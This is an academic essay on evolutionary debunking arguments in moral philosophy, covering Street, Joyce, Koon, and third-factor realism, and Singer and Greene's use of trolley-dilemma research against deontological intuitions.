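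These arguments are usually directed against moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist might say that cruelty would still be wrong even if everyone approved of it. If moral truth depended on people's attitudes instead, whatever shaped those attitudes would also have helped shape the truth, so it would be no surprise that the two match.

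### A dilemma for realists

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) argues that realists cannot acceptably explain how natural selection is related to the truths they believe in. She starts from judgements that seem common everywhere, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that someone's kindness to us is a reason to be kind in return. People could in principle have believed instead that kindness is a reason to hurt the person who showed it, but anyone who lived by such beliefs would probably have left few descendants.

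In Street's view, selection acted on older tendencies that need no language, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and these tendencies later influenced what people judged. She does not think people inherit the judgements themselves. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might often have felt they should kill other males' offspring, and females might not have resented it. People's considered moral views would then have been very different.

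If realists say that selection had nothing to do with moral truth, Street argues, then most of our moral beliefs would probably be false, since there are so many things we could have evolved to believe. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might end up there, but only by luck.

Moral realists could instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, just as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street calls this the tracking account. She compares it with a rival, the adaptive link account, on which the judgement "she helped me, so I should help her" works like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot stove. The judgement connects a situation with a response that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would have done so whether or not it was true.

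Street thinks the adaptive link account is the better scientific explanation. It assumes less, because it does not involve moral truths. It is also clearer. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see how failing to notice a moral truth would harm it. The account also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Our ancestors may have gained by saving their help for people who were likely to be relatives or to return the help. A realist who thinks outsiders deserve equal treatment can't say that this tendency evolved because it was correct.

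Street finds it far-fetched that most of our values are mistaken, so she rejects realism instead. She sketches an alternative in which what people have reason to do depends on which of their judgements they would keep after testing them all against one another. On this view, a man who thinks foreigners matter less can still be wrong, if he would give up that belief after such testing.

### The belief pill

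Joyce drew a more sceptical conclusion in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagined someone who believes that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and then discovers that the belief came from a pill somebody slipped him. Like the woman whose belief about prime numbers came from a hypnotist, he now has good reason to doubt his belief until he can check it, although he has not learned that it is false. Joyce thinks people who learn how morality evolved are in a similar position.

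So Street gives up realism to keep moral knowledge, while Joyce gives up moral knowledge. They also start from different evolutionary claims, hers about the content of moral beliefs and his about the capacity to make moral judgements at all. He thinks this capacity evolved because a conscience helped people keep cooperating when they were tempted to cheat.

This makes the pill an imperfect comparison. A pill that merely enabled someone to think about Napoleon would cast little doubt on what they then read about him in history books. So Joyce also has to show that the capacity would have led people to believe in duties whether or not there were any.

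*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (Levy and Levy, 2020) points out that Joyce has to limit his argument to morality. If it also undermined beliefs about what counts as good evidence, it would undermine the biology it relies on. Joyce also recommends that people keep using moral language as a useful fiction, which assumes they have some reason to do what is useful. Street can apply the argument more widely because she rejects realism about all values and reasons.

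In a later book, *Morality: From Error to Fiction*, Joyce argues that there are no moral facts, partly because moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, replies that Joyce's reasons for distrusting intuitions do not stand up to scrutiny. Even if intuitions were unreliable, that would not show that there are no moral facts, just as an unreliable witness does not show that there was no crime. Sinclair, in *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, also distinguishes arguments against the truth of moral judgements from arguments against their justification, and argues that debunking arguments are ineffective against a range of plausible views about moral truth.

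### Whether selection shaped moral beliefs

Philosophers often accept the evolutionary premise for the sake of argument. Levy and Levy think it is probably false, at least as Joyce and Street state it. If a conscience evolved to help people resist temptation, as Joyce believes, it is unclear why conscience would concern only how they treat each other. Someone who ate her winter stores in the autumn might have starved, so selection should also have given people a strong sense that they ought to save food.

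Levy and Levy also expect a specialised moral sense, if one exists, to show up in brain activity. In an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, people judged stories about harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts during brain scans. No brain area was active in all judgements of moral wrongness and only in those. This is fairly weak evidence against Joyce since, as Levy and Levy acknowledge, selection could have put existing mechanisms to a new use. But together with the doubts about whether people everywhere separate moral rules from conventions, it leaves little positive evidence for a distinct moral sense.

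Levy and Levy object that Street may have picked examples that suit her argument. Many people believe that racism is wrong or that future generations matter, and it is hard to see how these beliefs would have helped anyone reproduce. Few people believe that a man may kill his stepchildren, though that belief might have helped him reproduce. Attitudes to slavery and to the position of women have also changed much faster than genes could. Models of kin selection and reciprocity explain how animals behave towards one another, but they do not by themselves explain what people believe.

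Street accepts that culture and reflection can move people's judgements far from their evolved tendencies. This would account for the awkward examples, but it also weakens her premise, because the further culture and reflection can move those judgements, the less natural selection explains them.

Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, agrees with many of these criticisms but thinks a weaker premise survives them. Building on work by Sripada, he argues that natural selection gave people a general capacity to learn norms, along with biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. A bias here is mostly a feeling, such as warmth towards someone who has been kind, and culture turns such feelings into rules. These biases are simpler than the tendencies Street describes because they do not present any particular response as called for.

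For example, people might have an inborn reluctance to hurt members of their own group, while their culture teaches them who belongs to it. This would explain why societies generally restrict violence but disagree about whom people may hurt. Dale makes a similar case about food. In a study of 78 cultures, Fessler and Navarrete found that meat was much more likely to be taboo than any other food, though different cultures forbid different meats. Meat often carries disease, so Dale suggests that selection made people more easily disgusted by it.

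An account that allows for both agreement and variation could fit almost any evidence, but Dale says what would count against his. If most cultures had taboos about completely different things, there would be no reason to believe in shared biases. A taboo also isn't evidence for a bias if only related cultures have it. His example is a rule in many Aboriginal Australian cultures against being alone with one's mother-in-law.

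Dale's evidence is still too weak to support his conclusion. His main example is incest, for which he relies on the early reports from kibbutzim, which Shor and Simchai's interviews make less persuasive. People may also have noticed that meat made them ill. Even if Dale is right about incest, violence and meat, these examples do not establish his premise that selection explains most moral beliefs to a significant extent.

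Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that debunkers need only show that selection disposed people to accept two basic assumptions: that other people's lives matter, and that we sometimes ought to do things that we don't want to do and that won't benefit us. Nearly every moral theory depends on both, so if we accept them only because they made our ancestors cooperate, the rest of morality is in doubt as well. This argument avoids the dispute about a specialised moral sense, but it still requires evidence that selection, rather than learning, produced the two assumptions.

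Debunkers could also appeal to cultural evolution. Levy and Levy doubt that this would help them, because social learning has given people much knowledge in science and mathematics, and people who are good at finding the truth may also gain the influence to spread it. But conformity and punishment can sustain a rule in a fishing village even if the rule is to throw good fish back into the sea. A cultural origin could therefore be as insensitive to truth as a genetic one, depending on which social process spread the belief.

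### Whether reflection can correct the influence

According to Dale, the philosopher William FitzPatrick suggests that people could reach some moral truths by critical reflection, even if natural selection has distorted their beliefs. People do seem to reason their way out of evolved tendencies, as when someone notices that she cannot justify caring less about foreigners.

Street replies that evolution also influenced the beliefs people rely on when they reflect, because they test each moral belief against their other moral beliefs. The woman who changed her mind about foreigners may have reasoned that they suffer as much as her neighbours do and that suffering matters wherever it occurs. The first claim is factual, but the second is a moral belief, which selection may also have influenced. If most of her moral beliefs were false to begin with, making them consistent would not necessarily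 bring her closer to the truth.

This reply is strongest if selection influenced every belief that reflection could start from. On Dale's account, it may not have, because childhood and culture can also influence people's most basic moral attitudes. Reflection might then have some sound beliefs to start from. But a realist would still need a way to tell which beliefs are sound, and she could hardly do that without relying on a moral judgement. A belief from culture is also not automatically more trustworthy than one from selection.

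### Whether selection ignored moral truth

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has pointed out that even if selection is the ultimate explanation of our moral beliefs, the proximate explanation can still be that people respond to reasons. For example, a woman who sees a child drowning believes that she ought to pull him out. The ultimate explanation may be that people who protected children left more descendants, but the proximate explanation is that she sees he is in danger.

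A debunker can ask why the woman treats the child's danger as a reason to help. A creature with a different evolutionary history might see equally well that the child was drowning and feel no need to help. The proximate explanation shows that the woman is responding to a fact about the child, but we can conclude that she is responding to a moral reason only if we already accept that his danger gives her one.

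Other realists say that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. If goodness were simply helpfulness to cooperation, for instance, it would be easy to see how people benefited from noticing what was good. Street answers that the problem remains. If our attitudes determine which natural facts are the moral ones, the view is not realism in her sense. If they do not, realists have to explain why evolved creatures like us would be right to think that goodness is helpfulness to cooperation rather than, say, to one's own family.

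In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) defends the idea that natural selection tracked moral truths. He argues that it is less implausible than most philosophers assume and that the three main objections to it fail.

Pain may seem an easier case for realists. We evolved to feel it when something damages our bodies, and it seems bad whatever anyone believes about it. Street replies that a sensation counts as pain only if the person who has it is inclined to want it to stop. Some patients report that after certain drugs or operations they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it, and she doubts that it is still bad for them. If she is right, the badness of pain depends on the sufferer's attitude toward it.

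Realists can accept this. They can say that a sensation hurts partly because the person dislikes it, but that pain is bad regardless of what anyone judges. Many realists may only ever have meant that value is independent of beliefs and judgements, not of such feelings. This seems a good answer about a person's own pain, but a weaker one about morality, which also requires people to care about pain they do not feel.

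### Third-factor accounts

Some realists accept that selection did not favour moral beliefs for being true, but deny that a match between the beliefs and the truth would be a coincidence. They look for a third factor connected with both. According to Koon, David Enoch's third factor concerns survival and Erik Wielenberg's concerns consciousness.

Survival gives the simplest example. Selection favoured creatures that acted as if survival was good, so people came to believe that it was. If survival really is good, then what explains the belief also helps make it true, even though its truth did nothing to spread it. Similarly, two clocks set by the same radio signal can agree without either affecting the other.

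Koon objects that this assumes what is in doubt. The only reason to think survival is good is that it seems good, and it would seem good to any creature that evolved as we did. Without relying on moral intuitions, we would have no more reason to think that goodness depends on survival than that it depends on death.

Koon's own thought experiment shows how easily such accounts can succeed. The inhabitants of an imaginary planet, the Transarcturians, feel morally obliged to stay out of certain regions. When visitors from Earth ask why, the Transarcturians answer that the regions are forbidden. The visitors find lead there and infer that the regions once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged the inhabitants' eggs and sperm. Selection would have favoured an aversion to entering them, and the aversion has outlasted the thorium. Koon thinks that once the Transarcturians hear this explanation,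 they are no longer justified in believing that the regions are forbidden.

But a Transarcturian philosopher could offer a third-factor account. He could say that places that once held thorium really are forbidden, and that selection led his people to avoid exactly those places, so their beliefs about what is forbidden are reliable. This account is consistent, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who had begun to doubt. Realists can reply that our belief in the value of survival is much more plausible than his belief about those places. We do find it more plausible, but he finds his own belief obvious.

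Third-factor accounts show that if our basic moral beliefs are true, our holding them need not be miraculous. Street had claimed that realists must either say that selection tracked the truth or accept that any match between our beliefs and the truth is luck, and these accounts suggest another possibility. Whether they can also restore confidence in moral beliefs depends on whether it is fair to use a belief in its own defence.

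### Whether moral beliefs need independent support

Defenders of common sense, following the philosopher G. E. Moore, sometimes reply that we are far surer that torturing children is wrong than we are of any premise in a debunking argument. They conclude that we should reject one of the premises, even if we cannot say which. Joyce, quoted by Levy and Levy, answers that the debunker's evolutionary story also explains why some moral beliefs feel so certain, and that story could be true even if the beliefs were false.

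Koon answers with a story about Alex, whose colleague tells him she drugged his coffee. Half the people who take the drug see geese that aren't there. On his way home, Alex sees three geese in a field and concludes that he isn't hallucinating, because the geese are right in front of him. His reasoning is plainly bad, however vivid the geese look.

Suppose, for illustration, that the drug affects half the people in Alex's position, that anyone affected sees geese in every field, and that one field in ten really has geese. Out of 100 people, the 50 who are affected see geese, and so do five of the other 50, because they pass a field with real geese. So 50 of the 55 people who see geese are hallucinating. Seeing geese should therefore make Alex more confident that the drug has affected him.

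Koon draws a general rule from such cases. When we have evidence that a way of forming beliefs is unreliable, we should set aside the beliefs it produces while we decide whether to trust it. If the remaining evidence suggests, on balance, that it is unreliable, those beliefs lose their justification. Koon uses this rule to restate the debunking argument. We have good reason to think selection favoured our moral sense mainly because it promoted cooperation, a trait selected for one purpose is unlikely to serve another well, and we have no independent way to check our moral sense. On this argument, if moral realism is true, our moral beliefs are unjustified.

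The ability to read did not evolve by natural selection, but anyone can check it independently by writing a message and asking a friend to read it aloud. Koon thinks morality has no such test. If observation could confirm basic moral claims, it could presumably also refute them, and he finds it absurd that scientists might discover a duty to torture children.

The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that debunkers cannot show our moral beliefs to be unreliable without making moral assumptions themselves. If we may assume that pain is bad and that children need care, then selection led us to roughly the right beliefs, so there is no proof of error. Without any moral assumptions, we can't tell whether the beliefs that selection favoured differ from the true ones. A ban on relying on any belief in question would also threaten the rest of our knowledge, since nobody can check the senses as a whole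 without using them.

Koon replies that his rule gives us no reason to distrust the senses, because it applies only when there is evidence of unreliability, and we have evidence that selection favoured accurate eyesight. He also denies that we need to know anything about morality to doubt our moral sense. In his example, a physicist gives Pete a clicking box and says that it detects morphic resonance fields. When Pete learns from the manufacturer that the box is a defective metronome, he should stop believing that it detects the fields, even though he knows nothing about them. A device made for one job will usually fail at most others. A heart, for example, pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic.

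The example may not show quite as much as Koon needs. Pete trusted the box only because the physicist vouched for it, and the manufacturer has given him a reason to discount what she said. He has lost his support for the belief, but he hasn't gained evidence that the box is unreliable. Koon's rule requires such evidence, because a rule against all beliefs without independent support would also exclude beliefs based on the senses.

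He could say that most devices fail at most tasks, so the box probably fails at this one. But that guess is sound only if detecting the fields is no more related to keeping time than an arbitrary task is. In the moral case, realists think finding moral truth is related to promoting cooperation. Koon answers that they believe this only because of their moral intuitions, which they have to set aside. He may be right, but without moral intuitions it is also hard to say that the two are unrelated.

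Koon regards the requirement to set beliefs aside as the least secure part of his argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks people should weigh all their evidence together, including whatever supports the belief in question. On Kelly's view, learning about evolution could still reduce someone's confidence that cruelty is wrong, but the apparent wrongness of cruelty would count as evidence that it is wrong.

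### Moral truths that could not have been otherwise

An off-track process is usually described as one that would yield the same belief whether or not the belief were true. This description causes another difficulty, because many realists think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. On this view, if torturing someone for fun is wrong, it could not have been permissible with everything else the same. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has asked what justification could require of beliefs about such truths.

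One possible test of whether a moral belief is trustworthy is whether people would have believed something else if the truth had been different. This test doesn't apply if moral truths could not have been different. Another is whether the belief could easily have been false. If the truth is fixed, this depends only on whether people could easily have come to believe something else. Street's comparison with lions suggests that they could have, but it does not show how easily. Perhaps any intelligent animal whose young need years of care would come to think that parents should look after their children.

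Even if it would, this may not be enough for justification. Suppose the hypnotist could not have planted any belief except the true one about prime numbers. The woman could not easily have received a different belief, and this one could not have been false. Yet when she learns where it came from, she seems to have no reason to believe it until she sees a proof. Justification therefore seems to require something more, perhaps an explanation of why her belief would match the truth. Realists who accept this need such an explanation for moral beliefs, and third-factor accounts are an attempt to give one.

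### What realists and anti-realists can keep

Realists can reasonably deny that anyone has shown all moral beliefs to be unjustified. The evidence that natural selection determined the content of moral beliefs is patchy, and the evolutionary argument against them depends on a disputed rule about when people must set their beliefs aside. But realists have no defence that should convince someone who has suspended judgement about every moral claim, because they have to rely on some moral beliefs to support the rest. That may be acceptable, since people have to rely on their senses in much the same way, but evolution gives people a better reason to trust their senses than to trust their moral beliefs.

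An anti-realist like Street avoids this problem, because on her view selection helped to form the attitudes that moral truth depends on. But she has to accept that different attitudes would have made different things true. If intelligent lions reflected carefully and still approved of killing other males' cubs, the view she sketches implies that they would not be mistaken. Some people will find this harder to believe than the claim that evolution happened to lead us towards the truth.

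Koon suggests a different kind of anti-realism, on which morality is an illusion that evolved because it made our ancestors cooperate. This also removes the need to explain how we know moral truths, since on this view there are none. But he would then have to explain why anyone should keep acting morally. Joyce's answer is to keep morality as a useful fiction. Someone who regards her duty as a fiction, though, may find it easier to ignore when she is tempted to cheat, and Joyce thinks conscience evolved to help people resist that temptation.

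## Whether some intuitions are less trustworthy than others

Critics of utilitarianism often point to cases like Footbridge, where the theory seems to require the man to push but most people say he must not. If the reluctance to push comes from something that has no bearing on right and wrong, it is poor evidence against the theory. But utilitarians also rely on moral judgements, such as that fewer deaths are better. They therefore need a selective debunking argument, one that undermines the reluctance to push but not the judgements they rely on.

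### Singer on Footbridge

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that evolution explains why people judge Switch and Footbridge differently. For most of human history, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. They evolved an immediate emotional response to such violence, and the thought of pushing a stranger off a bridge triggers that response. The thought of flipping a switch does not, because nobody could kill that way until a century or two ago, too recently to have affected inherited emotions.

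Singer argues that it makes no moral difference that one way of killing was possible a million years ago and another was not. He concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a principle that justifies both verdicts. Because one death is a lesser tragedy than five, he thinks the man should flip the switch and should also push. He adds that we may still not want to praise people who can push a stranger off a bridge, because they might do it again when it would save nobody.

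One could reply that "five deaths are worse than one" is also an intuition. Singer accepts that it may be, but he thinks it has a different source. Selection favoured concern for relatives and for people who return favours, but it did not give humans a general love of mankind. He therefore calls the judgement about numbers a rational intuition, and compares it to the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe.

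Singer also rejects reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of adjusting a moral theory and our considered judgements until they fit each other. The method treats intuitions as data that a theory should match, but Singer thinks those intuitions may be evidence only of how our ancestors lived. He does not object to a version that lets us discard all our ordinary moral beliefs, but thinks it would no longer be a distinctive method.

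### Greene's dual-process theory

Singer drew on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene, who thinks two kinds of mental process compete to produce moral judgements. In his view, emotional processes produce what philosophers call deontological judgements, which forbid an act even when it would have better results. Slower, less emotional reasoning produces the judgements a utilitarian would make. In Switch, people feel little alarm, so they add up the lives and accept the sacrifice. In Footbridge, they feel more alarm, which usually leads them to reject it.

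In a 2013 talk, Greene compared the mind to a camera with automatic settings, such as "portrait", and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and easy but inflexible. The manual mode is conscious reasoning, which takes more effort but can deal with anything. Greene thinks people need both.

*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes the experiments in detail. In the first, published in 2001, nine people lay in a brain scanner and answered 53 questions, 33 of them moral dilemmas. Greene and his colleagues had sorted the dilemmas into personal and impersonal. A dilemma was personal if the proposed action would probably cause serious bodily harm to particular people, and the harm did not come from redirecting an existing threat. The footbridge dilemma was personal, and the dilemma about steering a trolley away from five workmen was impersonal. Personal dilemmas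 produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and impersonal ones in areas associated with reasoning and working memory. Later experiments with more people gave similar results.

In 2009, Greene and other colleagues tried to find out which feature of Footbridge people were responding to. They proposed that it was personal force, meaning that the agent's own muscles produce the force that hits the victim. If the man instead opened a trapdoor under the stranger by remote control, he would still be using the stranger's body to stop the boxcar, but without personal force. They concluded that people object most when someone intends the harm and also delivers it with personal force.

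Berker doubts that this study isolated personal force. Some of the cases differed in several ways at once, and the experimenters did not ask about forcing the stranger to jump at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping off. Participants also did not all imagine the same situation. Those who were unsure that pushing would save the five were more likely to think it wrong, and it is reasonable to doubt that a man's body can stop a boxcar.

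### How well the evidence has held up

Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. Greene predicted that people who approve of harm in personal dilemmas would take longer to answer, because they would have to overcome an emotional response. In the 2001 data, approvals took 6.8 seconds on average and rejections took 5.0. But the personal dilemmas included cases such as whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building to get rid of him. Nearly everyone quickly said no, which lowered the average time for all rejections.

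To see how this can mislead, suppose ten people answer two questions. All ten reject the architect's plan in 3 seconds. On Footbridge, five approve and five reject, all in 7 seconds. The average approval then takes 7 seconds and the average rejection about 4.3, even though people who approved of pushing answered as quickly as those who rejected it. When Greene and his colleagues removed cases like the architect's, they found no reliable difference in response times. A 2009 reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues also found that the data contradicted the prediction.

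Other results were mixed. A distracting mental task slowed people's utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, as the theory predicts, yet people gave utilitarian answers just as often, which was not predicted. Patients with damage to a brain area linked to emotion approved of personal harm more often than other people did, but the damage also extended to an area linked to reasoning. Watching a comedy sketch made people more likely to approve of pushing in Footbridge but did not change their answers about steering the trolley, which fits the theory well if amusement dulls the alarm.

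The sorting of the dilemmas was also a problem. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers which dilemmas offered a choice between a deontological and a utilitarian option. A majority thought that only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of the 22 impersonal ones did. Many of the scans therefore compared reactions to violence with reactions to other things, rather than deontological judgements with utilitarian ones. Activity in one brain area associated with emotion even predicted utilitarian answers. Berker still thinks the scans make the theory plausible, perhaps in a modified form. But the scans are better evidence that pushing someone alarms people than that utilitarian judgements come from reason.

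### Whether the science adds anything

Even if the theory is right, it does not follow that we should distrust the emotional judgements. Berker points out that emotions may be a good way to notice what matters morally, as many philosophers have thought. We also cannot call an emotional response an unreliable shortcut to the right answer unless we already know the right answer. An evolutionary origin does not distinguish the two kinds of judgement either, since the capacity to reason about numbers of deaths presumably evolved too.

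Berker thinks the best argument available to Singer and Greene is that deontological intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features. This argument needs the moral premise that it makes no moral difference whether harm is personal, and Singer and Greene both admit that no experiment can establish it. Berker concludes that this premise alone, if true, is enough reason to discount the intuitions, whether they come from emotion or reason, from one mental system or two, and whatever their evolutionary history.

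This is convincing about brain scans but less so about psychology in general. Suppose a judge learns from her records that she gives longer sentences just before lunch. Everyone already accepts the moral premise that the time of day is irrelevant to what an offender deserves, but without the records she would never have known that it was affecting her. The finding gives her a reason to review her sentences, and she didn't need a brain scan to discover it.

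The footbridge argument is harder to make because it is less obvious what people are responding to and whether it matters. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined five people sitting on a giant revolving tray in the path of a trolley. Someone can save them by pushing the tray round, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, even though it is violent and done at close range. If she is right, closeness alone can't explain why pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong.

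Greene's 2009 finding fits Kamm's case, because the bystander's death is only a side effect. But the finding also makes Singer's moral premise less plausible. People respond partly to the man's use of the stranger as a means, which many people think matters. They also respond to whether he uses his muscles or a trapdoor, and only this seems clearly irrelevant. Someone who accepts this should judge the push and the trapdoor alike, but she could condemn both.

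The philosopher Regina Rini has raised a related difficulty, which the lecture slides *Debunking Arguments* apply to Singer. If debunkers have to make moral assumptions, as Vavova argues, somebody can ask what caused those assumptions and whether the cause was reliable. Answering requires another moral judgement, which can be questioned in the same way. In practice, the questions can stop at a judgement that both sides accept, as in the case of the judge and her lunch. A selective debunking argument can therefore persuade people who share its moral premise, but persuading people who don't still takes a moral argument.

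### Unfamiliar problems

Greene's *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014) offers a second argument that does not depend on saying which features are irrelevant. In Blumenthal-Barby's summary, in *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics*, psychology can show where we rely on automatic responses but ought to rely on controlled reasoning. Greene thinks automatic responses can be good only if trial and error has shaped them, through natural selection, cultural change or a person's own experience. He thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if they were reliable on unfamiliar problems, meaning problems for which we lack enough evolutionary, cultural or personal experience. He therefore argues that we should rely more on conscious reasoning for such problems.

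For example, an Englishwoman crossing the road looks to the right out of lifelong habit. This keeps her safe in London but is dangerous in Paris, where she has to stop and think. Greene would say the same about an aversion to pushing people. Natural selection, parents and experience would all have encouraged it, but none would have prepared people for a case where a push saves five lives. How to treat an artificial agent may be another unfamiliar problem.

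Greene applies similar reasoning to moral disagreement. If two people know the same facts and still disagree about what to do, at least one of them has a mistaken intuition. Unless they can tell whose intuition is mistaken, both should trust their intuitions less.

*Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is hard to apply because every situation is new in some respects. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is in danger even though she has never seen his illness before, because he shows signs she has learned to notice. To know whether a problem is unfamiliar in Greene's sense, we have to know which experience an automatic response needs in order to work, and that requires knowing how the response works. If people presented with Footbridge are responding to the use of someone as a means, what is unusual about the case may not matter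 to their response.

Trial and error also needs a standard of success. The Englishwoman's habit succeeds if she crosses the road alive. In natural selection, the standard is leaving descendants, and an intuition that has met it for a million years may still be morally mistaken. Greene therefore has to assume that, on familiar problems, the responses that worked for our ancestors or our communities were also morally good. He must also assume that conscious reasoning does better on unfamiliar problems, although reasoning starts from premises, and some of those will be intuitions. His argument gives people a good reason to think carefully about new problems, but not a reason to reach utilitarian conclusions.

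### Whether concern for welfare survives

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that the reasoning Singer and Greene use against deontology also threatens utilitarianism. Greene had asked whether someone can comfortably ignore needy children far away, knowing that he does so only because his ancestors never dealt with distant people. Kahane replies that an egoist can similarly ask whether someone can comfortably make sacrifices for others, knowing that he does so only because evolution made him sensitive to their suffering. We could treat near and distant children consistently by caring about all of them or about none, and an evolutionary explanation does not show which we should do.

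Utilitarians might say that reason extended our concern from our own group to everyone. Kahane compares this to the case of a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A neighbour objects that the man's backyard is nothing special, so if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. The objection is consistent, but if counting grass is pointless, so is counting more of it. Likewise, if natural selection is the only reason we think our relatives' welfare matters, we can't justify concern for everybody's welfare just by extending our concern for relatives.

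Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer tried to resolve this difficulty in 2012. They argue that selection can explain why people favour themselves and their families, but not why anyone believes in universal benevolence, the principle that everyone's good matters equally. People who acted on that principle would have helped strangers even when this left their own children worse off, so selection would not have favoured it. They think people discovered it through a general capacity to reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways. In *Evolutionary Debunking of Normative Realism* (2017), Pellegrino also holds that a principle of impartiality is hard to explain by evolution.

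People may believe in universal benevolence for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Culture, like natural selection, can produce beliefs regardless of their truth, and Kahane notes that Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's utilitarianism as a leftover of Christian morality. Trade may also have encouraged the belief, since Enke's study of folktales linked markets to moral universalism. To exempt the principle from doubts about its origins, its defenders have to rule out such causes as well as natural selection.

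Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants universal benevolence the exemption but argues that it would not help. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it does not specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, utilitarians also need a belief such as that suffering is bad. Few moral beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary cause is enough to discredit a belief, utilitarians would have to give up the belief that suffering is bad, and universal benevolence would no longer have any practical implications.

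De Lazari-Radek and Singer acknowledge this problem, but answer that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none has an advantage over the others, and we can go on choosing between them as before. Kahane compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they admire him only because somebody brainwashed them, they should stop believing that he is great rather than resume the argument.

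Utilitarians could say that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, or that it is fair to rely on deep moral convictions when answering a sceptic. But people who think they owe more to their families can defend their conviction in the same ways. Kahane concludes that evolutionary arguments threaten either both beliefs or neither.

Utilitarians can best break this tie by saying that we know pain is bad by feeling it. Nobody can feel as directly that a sister's claim is stronger than a stranger's. Kahane replies that someone may learn through introspection that she is in pain, and what it is like, but not that pain is bad independently of her attitudes. This reply has some force against a realist like Singer. Still, the belief that pain is bad seems to have a source of support that partiality lacks, so the two may not be as evenly matched as Kahane suggests.

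### What a selective debunking argument needs

These disputes suggest that an argument against a particular intuition has to meet three conditions. The first is good evidence about what causes the intuition, and finding one cause among many is not enough. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease made Marx interested in alienation, he may have kept his views because he found good reasons for them. Causes matter more when someone relies only on an intuition, but even then the explanation must make it unlikely that she noticed something morally important.

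The argument must also include a reason to think that the cause is insensitive to what matters. The judge who learns about her lunch can conclude that she is failing by her own standards, whether or not she is a realist. So Kahane's claim that such arguments, like global ones, work only against realists seems too strong.

Finally, the argument has to give some reason to trust the rival intuitions more, even if they are not beyond doubt. Kahane stresses that debunking one belief does not by itself justify its opposite. Berker makes a similar point about the trolley cases. Even if deontological intuitions respond to something irrelevant, a deontologist can say that utilitarian intuitions fail to respond to something relevant, such as the fact that saving the five does not compensate the person who dies.

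### Sibling incest

The debunking case against the intuition that Julie and Mark did wrong is fairly strong. The intuition may come mainly from a childhood aversion or a learned rule, and neither would depend on whether the pair took the precautions in Haidt's story. It may not matter which explanation is true if some explanation of that kind probably is, as Kahane says of evolutionary explanations.

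The rival intuition is that an act is not wrong if everyone involved consents and nobody suffers. It at least responds to the details of the story, but it also has a cultural history, and people in many societies reject it. So someone who has only a feeling that Julie and Mark did wrong should give it little weight, but its weakness doesn't prove that they did nothing wrong.

None of this counts against the ordinary judgement that incest is wrong. Real cases often involve pressure from an older relative, and they may produce children. These are good reasons to object to incest even for someone who feels no aversion to it, and even if Westermarck was right about everything.

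### Partiality to kin

The causal claim is better supported for partiality than for almost any other moral intuition, and kin selection would have favoured partiality whether or not anyone owes more to relatives. This gives people some reason to doubt the bare feeling that being related creates a duty.

But people usually have more than this feeling to go on. A father can see that his daughter depends on him, that he chose to bring her up, and that nobody else is ready to take his place. All of this is still true if she is adopted, and most people would think he owes her just as much, so their judgement in that case is based on the relationship rather than the genes. A debunker could answer that selection also made people care about dependence and shared history. That may be true, but the same kind of explanation applies to caring about suffering, on which the case for impartiality depends.

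Selective debunking therefore fails against partiality in general, because nobody has shown that the rival intuition does better. It works better against particular forms of partiality. Suppose a man learns he has a half-brother he has never met, and feels he must pay the half-brother's debts before helping a close friend who needs the money more. If he can find nothing to support this except their shared father, he has reason to suspect that the feeling reflects natural selection more than a real obligation.

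### Acts and omissions

The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is the hardest of the three to debunk, because its cause is the least certain. The distinction may be inborn, or children may learn it from adults' rules and reactions. Communities may also prefer rules about acts because it is easier to check whether someone has kept them.

If adults scold children mostly for acts, children would learn to distinguish acts from omissions even if the distinction had no moral importance. But if communities draw the distinction because it makes clear what people may demand of one another, it reflects something that is important in many moral theories. Until researchers know more about what causes people to draw the distinction, the argument that it is merely a bias is incomplete.

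The rival view, that only the outcome matters, also has trouble with Foot's surgeon, because it seems to permit him to kill the healthy man if this would have no other bad effects. Utilitarians who call the reluctance to accept this another bias are assuming what they have to show. Nobody seems to have debunked the distinction as a whole.

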